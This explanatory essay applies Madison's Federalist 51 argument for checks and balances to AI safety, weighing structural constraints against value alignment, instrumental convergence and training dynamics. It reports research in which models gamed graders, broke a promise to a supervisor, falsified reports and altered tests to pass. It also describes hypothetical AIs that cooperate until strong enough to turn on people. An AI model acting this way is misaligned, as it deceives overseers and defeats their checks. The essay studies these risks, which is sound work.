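# Madison's "If Men Were Angels" Argument Applied to AI Safety

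## What Madison argued in Federalist 51

*The Federalist* is a series of newspaper essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published in 1787 and 1788, under the shared pen name Publius, to persuade New York to ratify the proposed Constitution of the United States. The fifty-first essay, *The Federalist 51*, appeared on 6 February 1788. Hamilton and Madison both claimed it, and the internal evidence points to Madison. It is now best known for the sentence "If men were angels, no government would be necessary." Madison argues in the essay that the way to make powerful people safe is to arrange their offices so that they restrain one another, because nobody can count on their being good.

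AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, has a similar problem with a different kind of powerful agent. An AI system that can plan, write software and act for long stretches on its own could do great damage if it had bad goals, and its developers have only imperfect ways of finding out what its goals are. One response is the Madisonian argument that safety from a powerful agent should rest on structural constraints, because the agent cannot be relied on to have good values. A structural constraint is a limit that works whatever the agent wants, such as divided powers, rivals, law or removal from office. The competing response is that an AI's values will decide the outcome, so the effort should go into getting those values right. Madison's reasoning has more steps than the slogan about angels, and perhaps only some of them apply to AI.

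### From paper limits to rival offices

Federalist 51 closes a series of essays that began with Federalist 47, where Madison defined tyranny as the accumulation of legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands, even if those holding it were elected. As Yuval Levin explains in *The Separation of Powers*, critics had complained that the new Constitution mixed the three branches too much, and Madison had to show how to keep them apart in practice.

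Most American states had tried to keep each branch of government within its powers by writing down where those powers ended. In *The Federalist 48* (1788), Madison called these written limits "parchment barriers" and used the records of two states to show that they were not enough. Virginia's constitution explicitly separated the branches, but Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, reported that the legislature decided cases that belonged to the courts and habitually directed the executive. Judges and executive officers depended on the legislature for their pay, and some for their jobs, so they were in no position to object. In Pennsylvania, a council of censors met in 1783 and 1784 to check whether the government had followed the state constitution. It found that the legislature had passed many public bills without first printing them for the people to read, violated the right to jury trial,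 taken over executive powers, and changed judges' salaries that the constitution had fixed. Madison attributed some of these violations to the Revolutionary War but most to the government's bad design.

Jefferson proposed that any two branches, each by a two-thirds vote, could call a convention to correct breaches of the constitution. Madison, in *The Federalist 49* (1788), agreed that appeals to the people should remain possible on great occasions, but he rejected them as a routine safeguard. A legislature could block the call by winning over one other branch, or even a third of that branch's members. If a convention met, the legislators, who were numerous and well connected at home, would win many of the seats and judge their own conduct. Madison considered reviews at fixed intervals hardly better. In *The Federalist 50* (1788), he doubted that an assembly set on a favourite project would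 stop for fear of censure ten or twenty years later. Pennsylvania's council was the only real trial of such reviews, and several of its leading members had held office during the years under review. The council split into two fixed parties, and Madison had never heard that its rulings changed what the legislature did.

By the start of Federalist 51, Madison had found what he called the "exterior provisions" inadequate, so he turned to the "interior structure of the government". He argued that each branch should have a will of its own, and that its members should therefore have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others and as little control as possible over their pay. He made an exception for judges, partly because the work demands special qualifications and partly because judges with permanent tenure soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them.

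Madison also wanted to give officeholders "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives, to resist encroachments of the others," because separation alone gives no one a reason to resist. Levin lists the means that the Constitution supplies: the president can veto bills, the Senate must approve appointments and treaties, and Congress can impeach and remove officials. Each gives one branch a small defensive role in another's work, which is why Madison could answer his critics that some mixing of the branches keeps them separate. The motive is the officeholder's attachment to the office, which Madison relied on when he wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A president who vetoes a bill because it would weaken the presidency may be acting out of vanity, but the veto still protects the public.

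Madison meant rival offices to supplement elections. He called "a dependence on the people" the primary control on government, and treated rival offices as "auxiliary precautions" that experience had taught mankind to add. Readers easily miss this ranking because most of the essay is about the auxiliary precautions. His reliance on elections is also consistent with his case against appeals to the people. An election decides who holds an office, while the conventions and councils discussed in the two earlier essays would have asked the public or its delegates to decide where one branch's power ends and another's begins, which he thought they would do badly.

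The later part of the essay deals with a second danger, that one part of society will oppress another. One protection would be a power independent of society, such as a hereditary ruler, that could shield the minority from the majority. Madison thought this "a precarious security" because such a power might side with an unjust majority as easily as with the minority, and might turn on both. He preferred to divide power between state and national governments and to rely on the size of the country, which would contain so many interests and religious sects that an unjust majority would seldom form. His objection to the independent guardian applies even if the guardian is not wicked at the outset, because nothing obliges it to keep protecting the minority.

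### The two conditionals about angels

The angels passage contains two conditional statements, one about the governed and one about their rulers. The first is that men would need no government if they were angels, since people who never wronged one another would not need anyone to police them. "If angels were to govern men," Madison continued, "neither external nor internal controuls on government" would be necessary. In this second case, the governed are still ordinary people who need a government, and only the rulers are perfect.

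Madison argued that when men govern men, the government must first be able to control the governed and then be obliged to control itself. He put the tasks in that order deliberately. *The Madisonian Scheme to Control the National Government* (Bednar, 2002) describes how Madison set out to cure the misconduct of the states by strengthening the national government, and then had to say what would control the new power. A government too weak to abuse anybody would have failed at the first task. Similarly, an AI system that is harmless because it can do almost nothing is of little use.

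Neither conditional proves that actual rulers need controls. The second, that controls would be unnecessary if angels ruled, leaves open whether some rulers who fall short of angels could also do without them. Madison's conclusion rests on the evidence from Virginia and Pennsylvania and on the wider experience he appealed to. A reader who doubts that even angels could safely rule without controls can therefore reject the second conditional and still accept everything Madison wrote about men.

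Madison's external control on government is its dependence on the people, who stand outside it, and his internal controls are the checks between its own parts. "Internal" can be misread as referring to conscience, and "external" to the laws and penalties that take over when conscience fails. The essay's opening, on "interior structure", suggests Madison's meaning, and a later line confirms it. He wrote that the state and national governments will control each other, while each "will be controuled by itself", meaning by the separate departments within it. Angels would need neither kind of control because they have conscience. Bednar's names for external and internal controls, "electoral control" and "interinstitutional conflict", are harder to misread.

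Political scientist Robert Dahl's well-known reconstruction of the theory can also cause confusion because it uses "external" differently from Madison. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (2013 edition), Dahl defines an "external check" as any reward or penalty, actual or expected, that comes from someone other than the person under restraint. The Senate's rejection of a president's nominee is therefore an external check in Dahl's sense but an internal control in Madison's. In an AI company, the nearest equivalent to Madison's internal control would be a team or system with the authority to block another's actions, not the values that a developer trains into a model.

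### How bad rulers have to be

The Scottish philosopher David Hume had already expressed the distrust of rulers more bluntly. In designing a constitution, Hume wrote in *Of the Independency of Parliament*, "every man ought to be supposed a knave", with no aim except private interest. Otherwise, he argued, liberty depends on the good will of the rulers, which is no security at all. Hume admitted that it was odd for a maxim to be true in politics and "false in fact". He explained that most people are more honest in private life than in public life, because a concern for their honour restrains them. That restraint largely disappears inside a party, where a man's own side will approve of whatever serves it and he soon learns to despise the other side's complaints. Because a senate decides by majority vote, the whole body acts as though it had no honest member even if self-interest moves only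 the larger part of it.

Readers of Madison disagree about how much of this he needed. Dahl attributes to Madisonian theory the sweeping hypothesis that any individual or group unrestrained by external checks will tyrannize over others. He treats this as an empirical claim, and a single decent autocrat would refute it. Law & Liberty's *The Rational Federalist* offers a more modest reading, in which Publius assumed ambitious, selfish officials much as an engineer designing a bridge assumes an extreme load, which won't come every day but which the bridge must withstand when it does. This reading fits Madison's words better. "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm," he wrote in *The Federalist 10* (1787), which implies that they sometimes will be. It is also easier to apply to AI, because it requires only that good values might be missing and that nobody can tell in advance when.

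Madison thought character mattered. A week after number 51, he defended a House of Representatives of only sixty-five members against opponents who thought it small enough to corrupt. Madison wrote in *Federalist, no. 55* (1788) that there is enough depravity in mankind to call for distrust, but that there are also qualities that justify "a certain portion of esteem and confidence". Republican government, he argued, presupposes those better qualities "in a higher degree than any other form". He added that if people were as bad as some of his opponents described them, only despotism could stop them from destroying one another. Six days later, Madison wrote in *The Federalist 57* (1788) that every constitution should aim first to find rulers with the wisdom to see the common good and the virtue to pursue it, and then to take precautions that keep them virtuous while they hold power.

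Madison went further in his speech to the Virginia convention in June 1788, where he said that "no theoretical checks" could make a people secure if they had no virtue. He meant mainly the virtue of the voters, who would use it to choose decent representatives, so that the country would not have to put its confidence in the rulers themselves.

Madison's claims deserve some discount because he was a politician in the middle of a campaign, and Dahl warns that he played down one difficulty and exaggerated another as the debate required. In Federalist 55 and in Virginia he was answering people who expected Congress to do all the harm it could, so he had strong reason to speak well of human nature. Still, the two halves of his position are consistent. If elections are the primary control, the scheme depends on voters having some judgment and decency. Checks between offices reduce a republic's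 need for virtue in its rulers much more than its need for virtue in its citizens.

### Capability control and value alignment

AI safety researchers often sort their methods into two families, a division that owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Capability control limits what an AI can do or what it would gain by doing harm. For example, a company might let an AI agent prepare payments but give it no access to the bank account, so the agent cannot send the money whatever its goals are. Value alignment gives an AI goals and values that lead it to act well. For example, a developer might train a model to admit its own mistakes, including those that no user would ever notice.

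Madison's rival offices belong with capability control, though they fit less neatly than withholding bank access does. A veto limits what the legislature can do, whatever the legislators want, but it gets used only if the president wants to keep the powers of the presidency. The first aim in Federalist 57, finding virtuous rulers, is closer to value alignment, although voters choose among people whose characters are already formed.

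### What the argument assumes about rulers

Madison's conclusion depends on conditions about what rulers are like and the situation they are in. He stated some of these conditions and left others implicit.

Self-interest is the most visible trait in Madison's argument. Rulers want to keep and enlarge their power, and this desire is reliable enough for the designer of a government to plan around. It makes rulers dangerous, but it also leads them to defend their offices against the other branches. An official who would give up the office's rights out of laziness or loyalty to a friend in another branch is no use as a check on them.

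Madison's argument also depends on rough parity, meaning that no party is so strong that the others together cannot restrain it. He did not expect parity to arise by itself. In a republic the legislature is bound to be the strongest branch, and he had pointed out in Federalist 48 that it alone has access to the people's pockets. He proposed splitting it into two chambers, chosen in different ways, and strengthening the executive. He worried that a president given an absolute veto, the seemingly natural defense, would lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones, so he suggested some link between the executive and the weaker chamber instead. These adjustments could work because the inequalities among human institutions were small enough for a clever arrangement of offices to offset.

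Rulers must also depend on others. In Federalist 57, Madison relied on the short terms of House members, who return to their former position unless voters renew their trust. They and their friends must also live under the laws they pass. A ruler who needed nothing from the public and was not subject to the laws would escape dependence on the people, the control Madison ranked first.

The rivals have to be independent of one another, or they may collude against the people their rivalry protects. Madison raised the case of two branches combining against the third in Federalist 49, but chose not to dwell on it. In Federalist 55 he called a corrupt bargain among the President, the Senate and the House improbable, because they stood on such different foundations and all answered to the same society. Federalist 10 gives a more general reason to expect collusion to be difficult: people who know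 that their purpose is unjust distrust each other, and the distrust grows with the number who have to agree. Bednar is less sure, arguing that the branches of the national government sometimes have good reason to drop their quarrels and compete together against the states.

The remaining assumption is that nobody can redesign the character of the people involved. Madison argued for it in Federalist 10, which is about faction, a group whose shared passion or interest sets it against the rights of others or the good of the whole. One can remove the causes of faction or control its effects. Removing the causes would mean abolishing liberty, which he called worse than the disease, or giving every citizen the same opinions, passions and interests, which he called impracticable, so he turned to controlling the effects. He was no more hopeful about rulers. In Federalist 49 he wrote that a nation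 of philosophers is as little to be expected as the race of philosopher-kings that Plato wished for. Voters could pick the best candidates available, and the prospect of the next election could keep them on their good behaviour, but Madison had no way of making a better kind of senator. AI developers do have some influence over the character of what they build, although they still argue about how much.

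## Whether distrust of human motives carries over to AI

Distrust of rulers depends less on facts about human nature than Hume's talk of knaves suggests. To the extent that it does depend on them, it may not apply to an AI. Madison's assumption that rulers are self-interested seems the least likely of his assumptions to hold, because people in office still want status, wealth and safety for themselves and their families, and an AI might not want any of these.

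### Why a designer plans for the bad case

Hume found it odd that a maxim could be true in politics and false in fact. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan largely explained this in *The Reason of Rules* (1985), a book about how to choose a constitution. They argued that someone choosing rules should assume people are worse than they are on average, because harm grows faster than misconduct. Suppose the damage an official does is the square of the amount stolen. Ten officials who steal 1 each do 10 units of damage in total. If nine steal nothing and the tenth steals 10, the average theft is the same but the damage is 100, so rules designed for the average official would fail to address most of the harm.

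Brennan and Buchanan also thought that bad conduct drives out good, as bad money drives out good money. An honest official who watches colleagues profit from their positions has less and less reason to hold back. So even a few self-seekers can make a pessimistic view of officials more accurate over time. As Law & Liberty points out, modern economists and political scientists often assume self-interest for the same reason Publius did, to study the cases that worry them most.

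The core of this reasoning fits in one line. Let q be the chance that an agent is bad, L the loss it would cause if nothing checked it, e the share of that loss that checks would avert, and c the cost of the checks, which the designer pays whether the agent is good or bad. Checks are worth having when

q × e × L > c

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent has a 2% chance of being bad (q = 0.02), a bad agent causes a loss of 1,000 (L), checks avert half of that loss (e = 0.5), and checking each agent costs 5 (c). The expected saving per agent is 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10, twice the cost. With a hundred such agents, two of them bad, the designer would spend 500 on checks, including 490 on agents who were never going to do anything wrong, and would avert 1,000 of the 2,000 in losses. The designer comes out 500 ahead while correctly believing that any given agent is 98% likely to be decent.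 The checks break even when q = c / (e × L), which is 1% here.

The inequality doesn't depend on selfishness. An agent counts as bad if it would do serious harm, whether from greed, a misunderstood instruction or an alien goal. For AI, the dispute about motives is therefore about how large q is.

The rule is easy to abuse, though, because a large enough L will justify almost any check on almost any agent, and people who worry about AI tend to put L very high. The estimates of e and c therefore need as much scrutiny as q. A check that stops half the harm from a mediocre cheat may stop none from an agent clever enough to get around it, so e can fall as L rises. And c includes any good that the restraint prevents the agent from doing.

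### Selfishness as a product of evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI safety, denied that human history is any guide to whether an AI's motives should be distrusted. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length study of how to build an AI that benefits people, argued that human instincts are complicated machinery that natural selection assembled piece by piece, and that such machinery does not appear in a computer program by accident. A person who gets punched feels an urge to hit back before thinking about it. An AI might work out that hitting back would deter the next punch, but it would have no urge to do so.

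Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to selfishness, by which he meant any set of goals centred on the one who has them. He argued that human goals are self-centred because natural selection acted mainly on individuals. An AI would still have reasons to look after its own parts, since it needs them to get things done, but people look after their computers for similar reasons without caring about the computers' welfare. He concluded that selfishness is something "added, not something that's taken away", so a selfless AI would have no temptation to overcome, unlike a saint.

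A natural reply is that any mind able to think about itself will come to value itself. Yudkowsky answered that if self-reference had this effect, a goal system would value the goal system, whereas humans value the whole person, which is what reproduces. His argument makes self-reference look like a poor explanation of human selfishness, but it doesn't rule out some other route to a self-centred AI.

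He then explained why people deceive themselves about their own motives. He imagined four equally able candidates for chief of a prehistoric tribe. The first admits that he wants the perks, so nobody has a reason to support him. The second wants to serve the tribe but does not claim to be better than the rest, so she has little to offer. The third wants the perks and falsely promises to do better than everyone else, but the tribe has evolved to detect lies. The fourth wants to serve the tribe and sincerely overrates himself, so he can make grand promises without lying, and he wins. Over many generations, selection favours people who seek power while honestly believing that they seek it for others.

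In *Why Does Power Corrupt?*, a blog post from October 2008, Yudkowsky described a young revolutionary who sincerely believes that the old rulers are corrupt and that the tribe needs new ones. Once in power, the revolutionary starts to behave like the old rulers without having planned to, because ancestors who exploited high status left more children. This explanation relies on a distinction from his 2007 post *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, in which he argued that people act on the impulses natural selection gave them and do not pursue reproduction as a goal. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, also from October 2008, he concluded that people should refuse to seize power for the common good even when it seems justified, because it would seem justified to them whether or not it was. The phrase "Among Humans" in the title limits this lesson to minds with this particular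 evolutionary history.

If this account is right, it removes a large part of Madison's worry. Madison wanted precautions to keep rulers virtuous while they held office because he expected office to change them. An AI without the relevant adaptations could take charge of something important without changing. Yudkowsky conceded that a reader might call the story of the revolutionary a just-so story, and it seems hard to test directly. The evidence that power changes people is stronger than the evidence for any particular explanation of why it does, but whether the pattern should extend to machines depends on the explanation.

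*Creating Friendly AI* treats rebellion similarly. Humans resent exploitation and low status because their ancestors competed for food and mates in small tribes, and some of those ancestors gained by overthrowing the chief. An AI that went wrong might still do things that people would call hostile, and Yudkowsky even considered an attempt to exterminate humanity, but the AI would act without resentment. He concluded that people worry about the wrong things, which was one of his reasons for rejecting an "adversarial attitude" towards AI, but he did not think that an AI would be safe by default.

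His argument also allows for an exception, because an AI would have human vices if something put them there. In 2001 he had in mind a young AI that would start nearly blank, with programmers building up its mind. Developers of today's language models begin by training them to predict enormous quantities of text, most of it written by people, who are sometimes selfish, vain or resentful. A model that predicts such text well has at least learned to imitate those traits. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that descriptions of AI in the training text affect how well aligned the resulting model is, and that later training weakens the effect without removing it. So a model can pick up a disposition from its training text. This doesn't show that models absorb human self-interest as a motive of their own, but it is no longer safe to assume that an AI starts out nearly blank.

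The argument has a more serious gap, which would remain even if the AI were a blank slate. Yudkowsky imagined an objector who kept insisting that an AI would notice that some human behaviour was useful and adopt it. He replied that the AI would adopt it only where it served the AI's ultimate goals, and that a Friendly AI would never adopt it where it harmed people. The reply works for an AI whose ultimate goals are friendly, but by the same logic an AI with different goals would adopt the useful behaviour even where it harmed people.

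### Power as a means to other ends

Computer scientist Stephen Omohundro developed this worry in 2008, arguing that advanced AI systems of almost any design would show certain "basic drives", which he defined as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, which means that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like hunger. Most people file tax returns whatever their other goals, for example, but they don't have a drive to do so.

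Bostrom combined this with a second claim, the orthogonality thesis, that nearly any level of intelligence could go with nearly any final goal. A brilliant AI's only goal might be to calculate the digits of pi. It would still have a reason to stay in operation, since it could calculate more digits that way. It would also have a reason to keep its goal, because a future version with a different goal would stop calculating. Better reasoning and technology would also help it calculate more digits. None of this requires the AI to value itself, so the conclusion holds even if Yudkowsky's point about selfishness is entirely correct.

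The step from having any goal to wanting resources needs the most argument. People mostly accumulate wealth beyond their basic needs for comfort or social standing, but Bostrom argued that even an AI without rivals or vanity would keep acquiring resources. His reasoning is roughly that an agent chooses whichever action best advances its goal. With advanced enough technology, it can turn matter, energy and time into almost anything, including computers, backups and defences, so extra resources nearly always have some use. The benefit may be small, but acquiring them can take even less effort than the benefit justifies. For example, an agent that built and launched a single self-replicating space probe could eventually collect the resources of many star systems. The agent continues as long as the benefit outweighs the effort and it has no better option.

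A small goal does not necessarily stop this process. Bostrom's example is an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but an agent that maximises its chance of success and has nothing else to do will take even a tiny gain. Discounting the future doesn't stop the process either. It makes the resources gained by launching a probe in a million years worth very little to the agent today, but it discounts the resources used for the launch by the same factor, so whether the launch is worthwhile does not change.

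Bostrom accepted the objection that something can be useful without being worth the effort or risk of getting it. He wrote that expansion may often not be worthwhile for agents without easy ways to acquire or use resources, and that the same may hold for agents competing with others of similar power. These are large exceptions. Most AI systems today run on hardware that belongs to somebody else, and a system that tried to grab more of it could be shut down. The convergence argument is therefore strongest for a superintelligence without serious opposition, and considerably weaker for agents with rivals of similar power. Rivals affect whether power is worth pursuing for Bostrom's agents, whereas Madison's rulers wanted it whether or not they had rivals.

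Another objection is that the paperclip example depends on an AI that maximises and never regards anything as good enough. An agent satisfied with 99% confidence that it had met its target would stop after a check or two. So would one that cared only about the task in front of it, or one that placed some value on leaving other people's property alone. Bostrom allowed for final values that require an agent to abstain from certain things. His example does show that limiting the target is not enough, and that a designer would also have to limit the effort. Even if such an AI is possible, it is a separate question whether developers can train a powerful AI to have these limits and keep them.

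According to the instrumental convergence thesis, power is useful for a wide range of possible goals, but developers do not draw an AI's goals at random from that range. Training might mostly produce goals for which seizing power is pointless, or mostly goals for which it is useful. Bostrom wrote that the orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and that it leaves open how easy any particular combination would be to build. Estimating q therefore requires looking at what training does, because instrumental convergence alone can't supply a value.

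### What training does to motives

After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. This is a form of selection, so Yudkowsky's style of reasoning, which predicts that a process will produce what it selects for, applies to it. He had considered AIs bred by artificial evolution, and thought that even if their goals could mutate freely, the result would probably be an AI intent on solving the problem it was given, not a selfish one.

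That was a good guess, but it leaves out a distinction that has since become important. The process rewards attempts that the grader scores highly, and these don't always solve the problem. A model could learn to do what its developers want, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Researchers call the second disposition reward-seeking. The two dispositions produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards the right things, so ordinary testing can't distinguish them.

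Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. They wrote thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained the model on them as ordinary text. One copy of the model got documents implying that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code while the company's leadership preferred double ones. A second copy got documents implying the reverse. If both copies then write code in the style their grader supposedly prefers, they are following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

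The design depends on the two authorities disagreeing. In early trials the documents described only one authority's preference, and the models tended to infer that everyone else shared it, so a model that adopted the grader's style might have been trying to please users. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise that as a test and behave accordingly.

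The researchers first tested the method on models whose loyalties they already knew. They trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users sided slightly with the grader instead. The researchers attributed this to weak training of that version and to the original model's existing lean towards the grader. That may be right, but it still means the method made an error that they had to explain afterwards.

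They then tested four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points during one run of reinforcement learning. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, whether the opposing authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Results changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so it is unlikely that later versions had merely become better at absorbing documents in general. The increase was clear on some tasks, but results were mixed on others.

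Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also ran a version of the experiment that tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then received a coding task it could complete only by breaking that promise. Some copies had learned from the documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. Others had learned the opposite. The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

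The late version's honesty depended largely on who it believed was grading its work. It also kept its promises in the condition where the documents said that its developers' leaders preferred a finished task. A human official with this disposition would be honest or crooked depending on whether the auditor was honest.

Training a model to cheat appears to strengthen its disposition to follow a grader's supposed preferences. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, supplied two models that had learned to pass programming tests by altering the tests. On one choice of coding style, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b followed the grader's supposed preference by a margin of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the margin rose from 2 points to 15. The fake documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, which suggests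 that the models had learned something more general.

It is unclear how far these results extend. The rising trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short programming tasks. The o3 versions had also not been through safety training, so the percentages do not describe the model that OpenAI released. In December 2026, the blogger vigji reported trying the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and not finding the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Olmo's training may have been too light or too narrow to produce it, or o3 may be unusual.

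Other evidence suggests that this is not limited to o3. Højmark and colleagues cite monitoring of the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 that found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's output had mentioned grading. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models as routinely taking unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program or playing down problems in their work. It calls this misbehaviour still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly similar to behaviour motivated by doing well in training and evaluation. However, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning aimed at beneficial traits improved behaviour across dozens of tests, including in areas outside the training, so the effect of reinforcement learning evidently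 depends on what it rewards.

Some researchers have begun to work out which traits training will spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price devised to describe how natural selection changes the frequency of genes. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in a trait's average level as

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / average w

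where z measures the trait, w measures reproductive success and Cov is their covariance, meaning the extent to which they go together. For a model in training, reward takes the place of offspring. Suppose half of a model's attempts involve thinking about the grader, and those attempts earn an average reward of 0.8 while the rest earn 0.6. If training simply multiplied attempts in proportion to reward, the covariance would be 0.05 and the average reward 0.7, so the share of attempts involving such thinking would rise by about 7 percentage points, from 50% to 57%. (These numbers are invented, and real training is messier.) Nobody needs to reward thinking about the grader for this to happen. It only has to go along with higher scores, and the paper accordingly calls such traits hitchhikers.

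Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It aims to replace verbal arguments about what training ought to produce with quantities that people can compare and test. The team tested the framework on several reinforcement learning set-ups and models. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to study when training should favour reward-seeking, and its hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training is diverse enough. The intuition is that a trick for one kind of task is reinforced only on that kind of task, while working out what the grader will reward is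 reinforced on every kind. If this is correct, it is a problem for developers, who also vary their training to make models more generally capable.

### Distrust without self-interest

Madison's distrust applies to AI too, but his reason for it mostly does not. There is little evidence that AI systems look after their own interests as people do, and Yudkowsky gave a fairly good explanation of why they might not. Two weaker claims replace self-interest as the reason for distrust. The first is that power is useful for many goals, at least to an agent strong enough to take it easily. The second is that training selects for high scores, which only roughly match what developers want. Neither claim shows that a given AI is dangerous, but together they make it hard to defend a value of q close to zero. When L is large, the rule for checks does not require much more than that.

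AI also has a counterpart to corruption by power, although it works differently. Bostrom's pi-calculating AI might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation produced the most digits, then turn on them once it was strong enough to produce more alone. To an observer, this would look like a good ruler going bad in office, but the AI's character would have stayed the same and only its options would have changed. Its earlier good record would be weak evidence about its goals, because an AI with good values would have had the same record.

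Reward-seeking raises a similar difficulty, and Højmark's experiment cannot distinguish between two possible motives for it. A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding changes to its values. Both would behave well under a competent grader. The second model would have no reason to keep behaving well once graders could no longer affect anything it cared about. The first might continue to behave well, or might try to take over the grading. Like Madison's officials, these models would be most dangerous when nobody could check them, even though their motive is stranger and perhaps less greedy.

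An AI without self-interest would also lack the ambition that Madison relied on to make his system run. He expected officials to defend their own powers without anyone telling them to. An AI that monitors another AI may have no such attachment to its post. If it seeks reward, it will monitor only as well as its grader can judge. A designer who wants AI systems to check one another would have to train the motive to do so into them, and would then still be relying on their values.

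## How AI safety came to separate limiting power from shaping values

In *Creating Friendly AI*, the 2001 book that traced selfishness to natural selection, Yudkowsky argued that an AI's values matter more than any restraint on it. He criticised what he called the "adversarial attitude", which means treating an AI the way people treat a human they expect to rebel or betray them. People with this attitude pile up safeguards against things the AI might do long after it has started to go wrong. He thought that was too late: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." (By "Friendly", with a capital F, he meant an AI that benefits people and does not harm them.)

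### Why Yudkowsky put values first

Yudkowsky expected AI systems to improve far beyond the human level, perhaps very quickly. A safety method that relied on the AI having limited intelligence, or on its believing something false, might work well for a while but would then fail completely. He therefore called it "conservative" to assume that nobody can forcibly constrain an AI. A design that is safe under that assumption stays safe whether or not constraints work.

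The rule for deciding when checks are worth their cost helps to show how much depends on this assumption. In that rule, q was the chance that an agent is bad, L the loss a bad agent would cause, and e the share of the loss that checks avert. The expected loss that remains after checking is

q × (1 − e) × L

With the earlier illustrative figures (q = 0.02, e = 0.5 and L = 1,000), the remaining loss is 10 per agent. A developer could cut it to 5 by improving the AI's training until q halves, or by improving the checks until e rises to 0.75. The choice would depend only on cost and difficulty. But if the AI is capable enough to get around every check, e is zero and the remaining loss is 20. More spending on checks then achieves nothing, so the developer can only work on q. Yudkowsky's preference for shaping values is therefore mainly a prediction about e, and someone could share it while thinking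 that bad AIs will be rare.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006) describes how programmers' control over an AI might change as it develops. While the programmers are cleverer than the AI, they can rewrite its code without its consent. Once it is cleverer than they are, they have to rely on the goals they have already given it. Those goals may have looked fine only because the AI was weak. For instance, a system trained to produce human smiles might at first be able to do so only by pleasing people. With enough power, it could fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces.

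Yudkowsky also considered conditions under which safety could depend more on institutions. If no single AI could do catastrophic damage, it might be enough for most AIs to be friendly, and the law could penalise researchers whose systems caused harm. The task would be easier still if human institutions could reliably recognise friendly AIs and give them power that people could take back, which is very close to what Madison called dependence on the people. Yudkowsky didn't base his plans on either possibility because he thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, so the first AI to pass some threshold might decide the outcome for everyone.

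So he doubted institutional restraint because he expected rough parity to fail, not because he rejected restraint on principle. Several companies have since released systems of broadly similar strength, each somewhat better than the last, which is not the situation he worried about most. His forecast was about more advanced systems, so it could still prove right, but developers have had years in which their checks could do some good.

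Yudkowsky also objected to the adversarial attitude because it encourages people to control an AI through the exact wording of its orders. In old stories about djinns and pacts with the Devil, a resentful servant follows the wording of a wish but ruins its intent. In golem stories, the servant bears no grudge but misunderstands its orders, so it digs a ditch ten miles long. In much of the 2001 discussion of AI, some people added clauses to a wish while others looked for new ways to misread it. Yudkowsky pointed out that someone who decides to cross the street never worries about misreading that decision as one to pave the street, because the same mind forms the intention and carries it out. He wanted to give an AI whatever produces people's wishes, so that it would arrive at the same wishes itself, and he called this work an "act of creation, not persuasion or control".

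Yudkowsky still wanted safeguards, but ones that a Friendly AI would put back if someone deleted them. He argued that the AI should agree that it needs them, because a programming error or a bit flipped by radiation might turn it into something that it would itself regard as unfriendly. Programmers could then explain this risk to the AI and ask for its help.

Safeguards that an AI must choose to keep are a reasonable way to guard against accidents, but they offer little protection if the AI's values were wrong from the start, since it might not want to keep them. They are therefore not a structural constraint. Yudkowsky could reply that nothing would work against a hostile superintelligence. That reply is much weaker for an AI with somewhat bad values that is no smarter than its overseers, because a safeguard it dislikes might still stop it.

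### Naming the two families

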